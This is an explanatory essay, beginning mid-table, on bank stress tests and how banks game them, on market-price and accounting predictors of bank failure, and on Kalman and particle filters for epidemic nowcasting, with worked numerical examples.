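| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
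| Fall in output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Lowest ten-year government bond yield | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve projected larger loan losses than in 2025, partly because banks had increased their lending by around 10%. It also projected higher interest income, which more than offset the increase in losses. Banks had earned more in 2025, and the Federal Reserve assumes in its models that higher recent income means higher income in a recession. That assumption could be wrong if the rapid lending that raised a bank's income also brought in weaker borrowers.

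In both scenarios, long-term interest rates fell, so banks made gains on their bonds. But in the third quarter of 2026, long-term rates rose sharply, and so did banks' unrealized losses. The June results may be a good guide to how banks would cope with a deep recession in which rates fall, but they are little help in judging the danger from rising rates.

### A published test that failed

A bank that knows the scenario and the models can calculate its result in advance. The US government has published both before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee and invest in American home loans. From 2002, their regulator used a stress test to set their capital requirement. The law required full disclosure, so the regulator published the scenarios, the equations and every parameter.

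Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. In September 2008, the government took control of both companies, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator had estimated the model's equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them, although lending standards had changed. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. In the regulator's scenario, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and eventually fell by 11%, but actual prices fell by 18%.

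Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. This version would have revealed a capital shortfall a year earlier, using only data that a regulator could have collected at the time. Adding the fall in house prices that later occurred would have revealed the shortfall at the end of 2006, but that result relies on hindsight.

Frame and colleagues suggest that the disclosure rule may be one reason the regulator left the model unchanged, because any important change required a cumbersome public process. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single case. Publishing the equations did not make them wrong, and a regulator that published new ones every year might have avoided most of the error.

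### How banks respond to a test

Banks have also found ways to improve their results without becoming much safer. In the late 2010s, some US banks bought what Barr calls macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have to keep renewing them, and the price would rise sharply once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

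European banks have even more room for manoeuvre because they run their own models, which supervisors then check. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, estimated those models from the loss rates published for the 2014 and 2016 tests. Their equation, in simplified form, is

log(loss rate / (1 − loss rate)) = a + b × economic conditions

Here a is a constant for each bank, and b is how strongly its losses respond to the economy. If a bank would normally lose 1% of its loans and a recession adds 1.1 to the right-hand side, the loss rate rises to 2.9%. If the bank changes its model so that the same recession adds only 0.7, the loss rate is 2.0%. On €100 billion of loans, that small change removes about €900 million of projected losses.

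The economists estimated that if banks had applied their 2014 models to the 2016 scenario and loans, total projected losses would have been about 28% higher than with the newer models. For the ten banks that gained most from changing their models, the difference averaged 15% of their core capital. The model changes cut losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most.

Changes meant only to improve the models wouldn't normally follow that pattern. Investors seem to have been suspicious too. Shares rose more at the banks whose model changes had cut their projected losses most, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debts against default. Both increases make sense if investors expected lower capital requirements, which would allow higher dividends but raise the risk of failure. They don't make sense if investors thought the loans had become safer.

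Still, Niepmann and Stebunovs could only estimate the banks' models. Their longer paper, *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), found that the models' overall ability to predict losses stayed about the same or improved slightly. The study is strong evidence against letting banks assess themselves, but weaker evidence about what banks would do if supervisors published a model that banks could not change. The problem of self-assessment would also arise if AI developers tested their own systems for a supervisor.

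Banks can also make their figures look better shortly before a test. *Gaming the test* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj) compared banks in the 2021 and 2023 European tests with similar untested banks, and found that the tested banks had made their capital ratios look stronger beforehand. According to a presentation of the study (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Hałaj, 2025), this was especially common among banks that later scored badly.

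A test can make each bank safer but the whole system more fragile. Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to hotels. If each splits its lending evenly between the two, the first can better survive a bad harvest and the second a slump in tourism. But either event now weakens both banks.

In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) found that the largest US banks' holdings have become more alike since 2012. Banks cut back on the kinds of loans that lose most in the test, especially banks that had done badly in earlier tests. In Europe, Barbieri and colleagues found that holdings became less alike around the time of a test. One possible reason for the difference is that US banks all face the Federal Reserve's model, while European banks use their own, but neither study establishes this.

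### The argument over disclosure

Since 2020, a large US bank's result has also determined part of its capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. It equals the projected fall in the capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In the first example, the bank's ratio falls from 10% to 6%. If its dividends are 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum brings its required ratio to 9%, though the requirement is higher for the very largest banks.

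Banks therefore want to know how the Federal Reserve arrives at the figure. The Financial Services Forum's *Stress Testing for the Largest U.S. Banks* argues that other capital rules are public and open to comment, and that banks could make better lending decisions if they understood the test. In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve to get more disclosure. The Federal Reserve announced the same month that it would reform the test. In October 2025, it published its models for comment and proposed to consult the public every year on its scenarios and important model changes.

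The banks have a reasonable point about fairness, since an undisclosed error in a model could force a bank to hold billions of dollars more in capital than it needs. Outsiders can also find mistakes that the Federal Reserve has missed. But banks have little reason to report mistakes that work in their favour. Barr expects them to challenge every assumption that raises their requirements and ignore those that are too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test.

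Barr also argues that the Federal Reserve already explains its methods in some detail, and that publishing the full models is like handing out exam questions in advance. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. They might rely on the official models and put less effort into their own risk management. Once they could predict their capital requirements, they would probably hold less capital above them.

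The new models were more lenient in some respects. According to Barr, the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. For the bank in the example, that would cut the buffer from 4.5% to 3.5%. In its proposal, the Federal Reserve said that a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks have an incentive to make more optimistic.

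Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models confidential and try several scenarios without changing any bank's requirement. But fixed requirements would match each bank's risks less closely.

### The freeze and the new rule

On 4 February 2026, the Federal Reserve voted to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models after hearing from the public (Federal Reserve, 2026). The June test went ahead, but its results did not affect the buffers.

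Barr voted against the freeze on banks' capital buffers because it kept them at outdated levels (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). The buffers did not reflect the growth of around 10% in banks' lending in 2025, which came mainly from credit cards and loans to businesses. Barr also objected in the statement that changes to the models had made the 2026 test less severe. The Federal Reserve describes these changes as limited adjustments that it had already made in 2025.

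The Federal Reserve approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A bank might find it harder to prepare for two shocks than for one, even if it knows both in advance.

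From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also calculate each bank's buffer from the average of its last two annual results. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the swings if results varied randomly around a steady level, because each year the average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces.

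But averaging also delays the response to a lasting change. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected fall in capital rises from 3 points to 5 and stays there, the average is 4 in the first year and reaches 5 only in the second.

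## Did market prices identify failing banks before they failed?

Supervisors run a stress test once a year, but investors reprice a large bank's shares and debt every trading day. Those prices depend partly on how likely investors think the bank is to fail, so economists can use them to estimate that probability.

### From a price to a probability

A credit default swap is a contract that insures against default. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and if the bank defaults, the seller covers what its lenders lose. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and its lenders would recover 40% of their money. The seller expects to pay out 5% × 60%, or 3% of the insured amount a year, and has to charge about that much to break even. Working backwards,

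yearly default rate ≈ spread / (1 − recovery rate)

The recovery rate is a guess until the bank fails. If lenders would recover only 20%, the same 3% spread would imply a default rate of 3.75%. Sellers also charge extra for bearing risk, because banks tend to default in crises, when losses hurt most. If this extra charge makes up 1 percentage point of the 3% spread, the default rate at 40% recovery is about 3.3% rather than 5%.

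Distance to default uses share prices instead. It is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's assets would have to fall before they were worth less than its debts. Shareholders keep whatever is left once the bank has paid its debts, and get nothing if the assets fall short, so economists can value shares as an option on the assets. In the standard model, which comes from the economist Robert Merton,

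distance to default = [ln(V/D) + (r − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here V is the market value of the assets, D the debts, σ the yearly volatility of the assets, r the risk-free interest rate and T the time until the debts fall due, usually set at one year. Nobody can observe V or σ, but the model links them to the value and volatility of the shares, which are public.

Suppose a bank owes 92 and its shares are worth 8, with an annual volatility of 50%. The assets are worth about 100. Since the shares make up 8% of that, the assets' volatility is about 8% of 50%, or 4%. Ignoring interest, the distance to default is 2.1, and the model's estimate of the chance of default within a year is about 2%. If the assets fall to 96, the distance drops to 1.0 and the chance rises to about 15%.

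Such probabilities can be far too low. Kerry (2019), in *Finding the Bad Apples in the Barrel*, cites estimates from a model of this kind that gave the investment bank Lehman Brothers a 0.1% chance of default six months before it collapsed in 2008, and 0.6% three months before. Lehman's estimated chance of default was still higher than that of some other banks at the time, so the model was more useful for ranking banks than for estimating how likely each was to default.

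A market-based capital ratio needs no model, only the market value of a bank's shares divided by its assets, which gives 8% for the bank above. A stock market boom can make this ratio look too healthy, so Kerry also tested a more cautious version. It uses the equity in the accounts, called book value, and reduces it only if the shares trade below that value. If a bank has equity of 5 per 100 of assets, its ratio is 2% when its shares trade at 40% of book value, but stays at 5% when they trade at twice book value.

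### The record around 2008

In his speech *Capital Discipline*, Haldane (2011), the Bank of England's head of financial stability, compared market-based ratios with regulatory ones. Kerry reports that Haldane found the regulatory ratio no better than chance at predicting which banks would fail in the crisis, while market-based ratios gave clear signals well over a year ahead.

Kerry, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, ran a larger test on 229 listed banks. Sixteen failed in the 2008–09 crisis and 15 more between 2011 and 2017, counting bailouts and government-backed mergers as failures. Kerry compared measures by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as weaker than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. The main regulatory capital ratio scored 0.58, a simpler ratio without risk weights scored 0.69, and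 both the market-value ratio and credit default swap spreads scored 0.87.

Kerry then chose an alarm level for each measure using data from 2001–09, and applied the same levels to 2010–17:

| Alarm | Failures caught, 2001–09 | False alarms, 2001–09 | Failures caught, 2010–17 | False alarms, 2010–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value below 1.5% of assets | 92% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| Cautious version below 1.25% | 92% | 19% | 100% | 18% |
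| Default swap spread above 3.5% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 62% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that a measure flagged. Even 18% is high when few banks fail, because across the whole sample it would mean flagging about 40 survivors along with the 15 banks that failed. Some of those survivors may have been close to failure, since governments and central banks supported many banks that they did not formally rescue.

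The share-price ratios still performed well on new data, but all 15 later failures were in the euro area, so the second test is closer to a test on one more crisis than on 15 independent cases. Default swaps did much worse in the second period. Kerry notes that governments had begun to make banks' lenders bear more of the losses, which may have changed what a given price meant. Swap spreads were also available for only about 60 of the banks.

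Kerry's alarms came much later than Haldane's result suggests. The average warning was about four months, and most were under six. Part of the difference may be that a bank can look weak long before it crosses an alarm level. In September 2007, the median market-value ratio was 5.6% at banks that later failed and 11.8% at survivors. An official comparing banks could have seen that gap a year before Lehman collapsed, but 5.6% was still far above the alarm level of 1.5%. The regulatory ratios that month differed less, at 7.7% for the banks that later failed and 8.7% for survivors.

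Share prices should also give earlier warning than bond prices. If the assets in the first example fall from 100 to 96, shareholders lose about half their money, while lenders can still expect repayment in full. Bond spreads therefore hardly move until a bank is close to default. Economists confirmed this pattern for European banks between 1991 and 2001. Distance to default predicted trouble 6 to 18 months ahead, whereas bond spreads reacted only in the last few months. No bank in the sample formally went bankrupt, so the economists counted 32 severe credit-rating downgrades as failures. Nineteen of the downgraded banks later got public support or had a major restructuring.

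### Predicting failure from public accounts

Market prices exist only for listed banks, but nearly every bank publishes accounts. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) uses the accounts of about 37,000 US banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. The data run from 1863 to 2024, with a gap between 1941 and 1959. The paper's model predicts failure from a bank's income or retained profits, its reliance on expensive funding such as wholesale borrowing, its recent growth, its age and the state of the economy.

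Using only data from earlier years, the model predicted failures within the next year with an AUC of 0.85 for 1863–1934 and 0.945 for 1959–2024. For failures within five years, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.81. With false alarms at 10% of surviving banks, the model identified 67% of failures in the older period and 92% in the modern one.

Those figures would be less useful to a supervisor than they seem, because only about 0.34% of modern banks failed in a typical year. Among 10,000 banks, the model would flag 31 of the 34 that were about to fail, but also nearly 1,000 others, so only about 3% of the flagged banks would fail within the year. The list would help a supervisor decide which banks to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for closing them.

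One reason accounts predict failure so well when regulatory capital ratios do so badly is that the model uses other figures from the same accounts. A bank with capital of 10% that loses 1% of its assets in a year still reports 9%, which looks healthy, but a loss of that size is a serious warning. Kerry did not test income, but in the modern period income and the bank's age alone gave an AUC of 0.94.

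Banks also have more room to influence a capital ratio. They can delay recognising losses, and the risk weights are another source of error. Kerry cites a 2013 study by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, in which 32 banks assessed the same imaginary portfolio. Their risk weights differed enough to move a capital ratio by about 2 percentage points in either direction. In the Bank of England's *Capital discipline remarks by Andy Haldane*, Haldane thought the error in reported ratios might be several percentage points, which for a bank is "the difference between life and death". Kerry's example is the British bank RBS, which had the highest regulatory ratio of the five large UK banks four months before its bailout.

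The timing of failures also makes the accounts look more accurate. Supervisors usually decide when a modern US bank closes, and they often act late. After the 2008 crisis, bank failures peaked in 2010, when the accounts had already recorded many of the losses. The modern AUC therefore understates how hard it was for a supervisor to get a warning in 2007.

The European study compared prices with accounts and found that distance to default added a little to the information in the accounts, while bond spreads added nothing. Correia and colleagues did not test share prices, so the two studies can't show which method would do better on the same banks.

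### Expected rescues and missed risks

Lenders who expect a government to repay them have less reason to worry about default. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing each year and lenders would recover 40% of their money without a rescue, but they expect the government to repay them in full in two out of three failures. The fair spread falls from 3% to 1%. Anyone who ignored the possible rescue would infer from that spread a 1.7% chance of failure.

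Governments rarely protect shareholders in the same way, so this problem affects share prices less. In the European study, bond spreads predicted trouble only at smaller banks, which investors didn't expect governments to save, while distance to default predicted it whether or not a rescue was likely. An implicit guarantee still affects share prices, though, because it lets a bank borrow more cheaply, which raises its profits and therefore its market value.

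A more basic limit is that investors can be wrong. Kerry found that, until the first strains in 2007, default swap spreads were almost the same for banks that later failed and banks that survived. *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (Sarin and Summers, 2016) reports that the average spread for the six largest US banks was about 0.32% from 2004 to 2007. If creditors recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, that spread implies a default rate of only about 0.5% a year. Prices gave little warning of the crisis, but once it began they were good at separating weak banks from strong ones. At the height of the crisis they overshot, and Kerry's alarms covered banks holding around half of the sample's assets.

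### Can a falling price cause a failure?

Kerry suggests that a falling share price might predict failure partly by helping to cause it. Depositors who see the price collapse may withdraw their money, and a low price makes it harder for the bank to raise new capital. Kerry did not test how often this happens.

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out when a run could bring down a solvent bank. Suppose a bank has cash of 10, loans with a face value of 90, and deposits of 90. If it stays open, it can repay everyone as long as the loans bring in at least 80. If a run forces it to close and closure destroys 10% of the loans' value, the loans must be worth about 89 beforehand to cover the remaining 80 of deposits. Fear alone can therefore cause the failure only if the loans are worth between 80 and about 89. Below that range the bank will fail anyway, and above it depositors have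 no reason to run.

Historical evidence suggests that few failed banks were in that range. Before federal deposit insurance, about a quarter of failing US banks lost more than 20% of their deposits just before they closed. But *Failing Banks* found that failures with large withdrawals were as predictable from the banks' earlier accounts as other failures were. Receivers, the officials who sold off failed banks' assets, recovered an average of only 52% of book value. Runs on solvent banks could explain fewer than 8% of these failures if closure destroyed none of the assets' value, and up to 22% if it destroyed 20%.

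This is good evidence that most falling prices would reflect real losses, though it comes from deposits rather than share prices. The study leaves out banks that temporarily stopped withdrawals and later reopened, so it can't show how much runs harmed banks that survived. In the Great Depression, more banks failed than the model predicted, so panic may matter most in the worst crises.

### Did large banks become safer after 2008?

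After the crisis, regulators required banks to hold much more capital, and many officials concluded that banks were far safer. Sarin and Summers checked whether investors agreed. If a bank's assets stay equally risky, its share volatility should fall in proportion to its ratio of assets to equity. At the six largest US banks, the average regulatory capital ratio rose from 8.4% to 13.3%, so volatility should have fallen from 24.7% to about 15.6%.

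| Average for the six largest US banks | Before the crisis | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share volatility | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Share volatility relative to the market's | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| Default swap spread | 0.32% | 0.94% |
| Chance of shares halving in a year, from option prices | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Market value of equity relative to assets | 14% | 10% |

Sarin and Summers think the main reason is that banks had lost much of their franchise value, the value of the profits investors expect them to earn. Those profits could have absorbed losses too. In 2006, the six banks' shares were worth $492 billion more than the equity in their accounts, but by 2015 the difference was only $13 billion. On this view, the banks' new capital had replaced lost franchise value.

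Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen replied that investors had underestimated risk before the crisis, which makes that period a poor benchmark. Sarin and Summers partly agree, but argue that this can't explain everything because volatility in 2015 was still higher than the added capital implied. Their own figures partly support Yellen, since average volatility in 1995–2005 was 33.7%, well above the 2015 level.

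Others questioned whether a lower market value means more danger. Donald Kohn, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said it might be a good sign that banks looked riskier if the reason was that investors had stopped counting on rescues. But that change in expectations alone wouldn't explain why options implied a greater chance of a collapse in share prices, since rescues mainly protect a bank's lenders rather than its shareholders.

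The economist Thomas Philippon calculated that lower profits and a higher perceived risk of default could together account for most of the fall in market value. He added that a rule forcing banks to hold safe, low-yielding assets would reduce their profits and share prices, but could make a failure less damaging to everyone else.

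## What mathematics do these methods share?

Case nowcasts, back-calculations and GDP nowcasts all work from something people can see to something they can't. Statisticians describe this kind of problem with a state-space model, which has two equations. The transition equation describes how the hidden state changes from one day to the next, and the observation equation describes how an indicator depends on it:

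x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + q(t)

y(t) = g(x(t)) + r(t)

Here x is the hidden state, y is the indicator, q is the unpredictable part of the change in x, and r is measurement error. In a simple epidemic model, f might multiply yesterday's infections by 1.1, and g might multiply today's infections by the share that get reported.

### Predict, then update

A filter is a rule that updates an estimate of the hidden state each time an observation arrives. A Bayesian filter keeps a probability for every possible value of the state and repeats two steps. The first step predicts today's state from yesterday's estimate, by adding up all the ways of reaching each value:

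p(x(t) | earlier data) = sum over x(t−1) of p(x(t) | x(t−1)) × p(x(t−1) | earlier data)

The vertical bar means "given". The second step multiplies each probability by how likely today's observation would be if that value were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(x(t) | all data so far) ∝ p(y(t) | x(t)) × p(x(t) | earlier data)

Suppose a town either has an outbreak or doesn't, and the chance that it had one yesterday was 10%. An outbreak lasts into the next day with probability 90%, and one begins on a quiet day with probability 5%. The predicted chance of an outbreak today is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. Today's number of clinic visits is four times as likely in an outbreak as on a quiet day. The updated chance is therefore 4 × 0.135 / (4 × 0.135 + 0.865), or 38%, and tomorrow's prediction starts from that 38%.

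If both equations are linear and all the errors follow bell curves, a mean and a variance describe the whole distribution. The two steps then have an exact solution, as *A Gaussian Sum Filter for Unifying Gaussian and Particle Filters* (2026) notes. This solution is the Kalman filter. When the observation measures the state directly, its update is

weight = prediction variance / (prediction variance + observation variance)

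new estimate = prediction + weight × (observation − prediction)

new variance = (1 − weight) × prediction variance

Suppose a model predicts 100 infections with a variance of 100, and a survey finds 130 with a variance of 300. The weight on the survey is 100/(100 + 300), or 0.25. The new estimate is 100 + 0.25 × (130 − 100) = 107.5, and its variance is 75, lower than that of either the prediction or the survey.

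Predicting tomorrow's state requires a transition equation. *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (2017) uses the simplest one, a random walk, in which tomorrow's state is today's plus a random change. If that change has a variance of 25, tomorrow's prediction is 107.5 with a variance of 75 + 25 = 100. The weight on tomorrow's survey is therefore 0.25 again, and it stays at 0.25 from then on. Today's survey contributes 25% of the estimate, yesterday's 19%, the one before that 14%, and so on. If the daily change had a variance of 150, the weight would settle at 0.5, and old surveys would count for much less.

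### Late reports

Many of the reports that reach a health department today describe earlier days. The analyst can deal with this by including those days in the state. If half of cases arrive on the same day, 30% the next day and 20% the day after, the observation equation is

reports(t) = 0.5 × I(t) + 0.3 × I(t−1) + 0.2 × I(t−2) + error

and the state on day t is the list of all three infection counts. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, advise going back further than the longest reporting delay. The list must also cover the longest gap between one person's case and the cases that person causes, because those earlier infections are still producing new ones.

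A late report improves the estimate for today as well as for the day it describes. In the Kalman example, yesterday's estimate was 107.5 with a variance of 75, and today's prediction is 107.5 with a variance of 100. If a second survey of yesterday's infections now arrives, showing 127.5 with a variance of 75, yesterday's estimate rises by half the difference, to 117.5. Today's prediction also rises to 117.5, because today's state is yesterday's plus a change that the late survey doesn't measure. The variances fall to 37.5 for yesterday and 62.5 for today.

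*Improved Disease Outbreak Detection* (Rosato, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on simulated outbreaks. The standard filter used a report only if it arrived on the day it described. A version that re-estimated a block of recent days each time was more accurate and raised fewer false alarms.

### The present, the past and the future

Estimating the present state from the data so far is filtering. Smoothing means estimating a past state using data that arrived later, and forecasting means estimating a future state. The same model can do all three, but with different uncertainty. These are the variances in the Kalman example once the weight has settled at 0.25:

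| Task | Day estimated | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | A day well in the past | 43 |
| Filtering | Today | 75 |
| Forecasting | Ten days from now | 325 |

A nowcast is less certain than the estimate the same model gives for that day a month later. The later estimate still has some variance, because later surveys measure later states and provide only indirect evidence about the earlier one.

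A forecast repeats the prediction step with no observations to correct it. Steyn and colleagues used forecasts to estimate whether New Zealand had eliminated Covid-19 in 2020. They ran the model forward 28 days many times, assuming no new imported cases. By 4 June, 84.3% of the runs had no new infections.

### Particle filters

The Kalman filter is exact only for linear equations and bell-curve errors, and epidemics meet neither condition. New infections depend on the number of infectious people multiplied by the number still susceptible, which is not linear. When there are only a few cases a day, a bell curve gives some probability to negative counts. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2024) concludes that adapted Kalman filters are unlikely to be accurate enough for such models.

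A particle filter replaces the bell curve with thousands of simulated epidemics, called particles. It simulates one more day of each epidemic, with random variation, and weights each particle by how well it matches the new data. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Suppose three particles predict 5, 10 and 20 reports, and 10 arrive. With Poisson errors, the three particles give exactly 10 reports a chance of 1.8%, 12.5% and 0.6%. Scaled to total 100%, these chances become weights of 12%, 84% and 4%, so most of the new set will be copies of the second particle.

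This can represent distributions with more than one peak. One of the models that Steyn and colleagues fitted to New Zealand's first wave produced two plausible estimates of when the virus spread fastest. The reproduction number peaked either at about 7.3 on 17 March or at about 5.8 on 22 March. A single bell curve would have put the most likely date in between.

The drawback is that a few particles can get nearly all the weight. The effective number of particles is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, or only 1.4 out of 3 in the example. Steyn and colleagues used 1,000 to 100,000 particles for their small models. For large systems such as the atmosphere, the number needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system, according to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), so forecasters mostly use bell-curve approximations instead.

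### What the data can't separate

Recorded cases equal infections multiplied by ascertainment, the fraction of infections that are recorded. A count of 1,000 cases could mean 10,000 infections with 10% ascertainment or 2,000 with 50%. Both would produce the same count, so the update step leaves their relative probabilities as the analyst's prior beliefs set them. The number of infections therefore can't be identified from cases alone, but the growth rate can be if ascertainment stays constant.

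We might hope that a complete epidemic curve would reveal the number of infections. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so a large number of hidden infections should make the peak come sooner. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, proved that this doesn't work in a standard epidemic model, even with perfect hospital records. These two epidemics, for example, would produce the same cases and hospital admissions every day:

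| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| People susceptible at the start | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of infections reported | 50% | 100% |
| Risk of transmission between any two people | Normal | Double |
| Chance that an infection leads to hospital | 2% | 4% |

Epidemic A always has twice as many infections as epidemic B, in which half the population was immune from the start and the virus spreads more easily among the rest. An analyst who knew that everyone had been susceptible could rule out B. That is why *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020), which assumes that nearly everyone is susceptible at first, finds that the share of infections that is reported can become identifiable as an outbreak matures. Mielke and Christiansen found that reinfections can also make it possible to distinguish such epidemics. Otherwise they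 recommend outside evidence, such as random surveys or antibody tests.

Random variation might provide another clue. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, consider a disease in which each case leads to an average of 0.8 new cases a week later and another 5 a week come from elsewhere. With full reporting, the correlation between one week's cases and the next is 0.8. If only 40% of cases get reported, chance decides which ones, and their formula gives a correlation of 0.52. An analyst who assumed full reporting would therefore take 0.52 for the reproduction number. Dividing the counts by 0.4 would correct the average but not the correlation. (In a large, fast-growing epidemic this matters much less, because the growth swamps the random variation.)

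Slater and Bebeziqi show that the mean, variance and correlation of the reported cases are enough to recover the 40% reporting rate, but only if infections vary exactly as the model assumes. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) allows for extra variation and finds that models with quite different reporting rates then fit almost equally well. Slater and Bebeziqi acknowledge the problem and suggest assuming that several regions share some parameters. Real infections vary more than a Poisson model allows, for example when one person infects dozens, so a reporting rate estimated from case counts alone deserves little trust.

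### When a model is too confident

If an analyst in the Kalman example wrongly assumes that the state never changes, each survey reduces the variance and nothing increases it again. After 27 surveys the variance is 10, and the next survey gets a weight of only 10/310, or about 3%. If the true number of infections then jumps from 100 to 200, the estimate reaches only about 121 after eight days. The original filter, which allowed for daily changes, would reach about 190.

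*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* calls it filter divergence when a filter's stated uncertainty keeps shrinking while its actual error grows. New data have little effect because the stated uncertainty is so small.

Analysts can detect the problem by comparing each observation with the prediction made just before it. They square the difference and divide it by the expected variance, which is the prediction variance plus the observation variance. The result should average 1. In the first update it was 30²/400, or 2.25, which is not unusual for a single day. For the overconfident filter, it would be about 32 on the day of the jump and about 20 eight days later. Nearly all the differences would also have the same sign, whereas in a sound filter they are uncorrelated from day to day. An average well below 1 suggests the opposite fault, that the model's variances are too large.

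Engineers who track aircraft often discard observations that are far from the prediction, because some of them are errors. In the example, a rule that normally accepts 95% of surveys would reject almost every one after the jump, and the estimate would stay near 100 indefinitely. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that discarding data also distorts the check. By its formula, a correctly tuned filter with that 95% rule would have an average of 0.76 among the surveys it accepted, instead of the expected 1. An analyst who didn't account for this would think the assumed measurement error was too large and reduce it, which would cause the filter to reject even more good data.

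Epidemiologists more often check the coverage of a model's intervals, as Johnson and colleagues did for nowcasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that most of the models it compared were overconfident by this measure.

A model whose intervals contain the observed data can still get the hidden state wrong. Steyn and colleagues fitted two models to New Zealand's first wave. The first wrongly treated people infected abroad as cases of local spread, and put the peak reproduction number at 6.8. The second separated out those infections, allowed for noise in reporting, and put the peak at 1.7. The 95% intervals contained 97.9% of daily case counts in the first model and 100% in the second. Judged on coverage alone, the first model would look slightly better, because 97.9% is closer to 95%.

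A model can also predict the observed data much worse than another and still give a similar estimate of the hidden state. For cases in 2024, a model that ignored the weekly reporting cycle had 5.4 times the error of one that included it when matching daily counts, but the two gave similar reproduction numbers. Checking predictions tests the estimate of the hidden state only to the extent that a wrong estimate would have led to different predictions.

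### Where each method fits

Case nowcasts, back-calculation and factor models fit the framework directly:

| Method | Hidden state | Observation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Case nowcast | Cases on each recent day | Share reported after each delay |
| Back-calculation | Infections on each past day | Fatality rate and delay to death |
| Factor model of GDP | Common movement in the economy | How strongly each series responds to it |

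Back-calculation is a smoothing problem, and the transition equation supplies the extra assumption that keeps it stable.

Sewage readings also fit the model if the hidden state includes the amount of virus each infected person sheds and the analyst lets that amount change slowly. The analyst can't tell more infections from more shedding using the readings alone, so they still need an occasional random survey.

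A bond that a bank values at historical cost is an extreme case. Its book value doesn't change when its market price falls, so a filter should give that observation zero weight. A more sophisticated filter wouldn't help, but the bank could estimate the market price almost immediately from the bond's maturity and current market yields.

Market prices are harder to include as observations because they are other people's estimates. Investors have already read the bank's accounts, so an analyst who treats the accounts and the share price as independent observations may count the same information twice. In the Kalman example, one survey reduced the variance from 100 to 75. If the analyst mistook a copy of that survey for a second one, the calculated variance would fall to 60, although the copy adds no information. Prices can also change the state being estimated if depositors withdraw money when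 they see a bank's shares fall, in which case the transition equation has to include the price.

A stress test fits only in part. Memon and colleagues add an action, a(t), to the transition equation of an epidemic model, so that the next state depends on the current state and on what the authorities do. A stress test has the same form, with a hypothetical shock in place of the action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), shock)

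A bank stress test runs the prediction step from an estimate of the bank's present capital, so an error in that estimate carries over into the result. Unlike a forecast, the test doesn't include an estimate of how likely the shock is. The transition function f can be checked against observations only if something close to the scenario happens.

Strategic reporting violates a more basic assumption of the ordinary observation equation, that a report depends only on the hidden state and chance, and not on who will read it. If regulators require a capital ratio of 7% and every bank below that level finds a way to report exactly 7%, a report of 7% is as consistent with a true ratio of 3% as with 6%. A hundred such reports would not distinguish the two any better than one.

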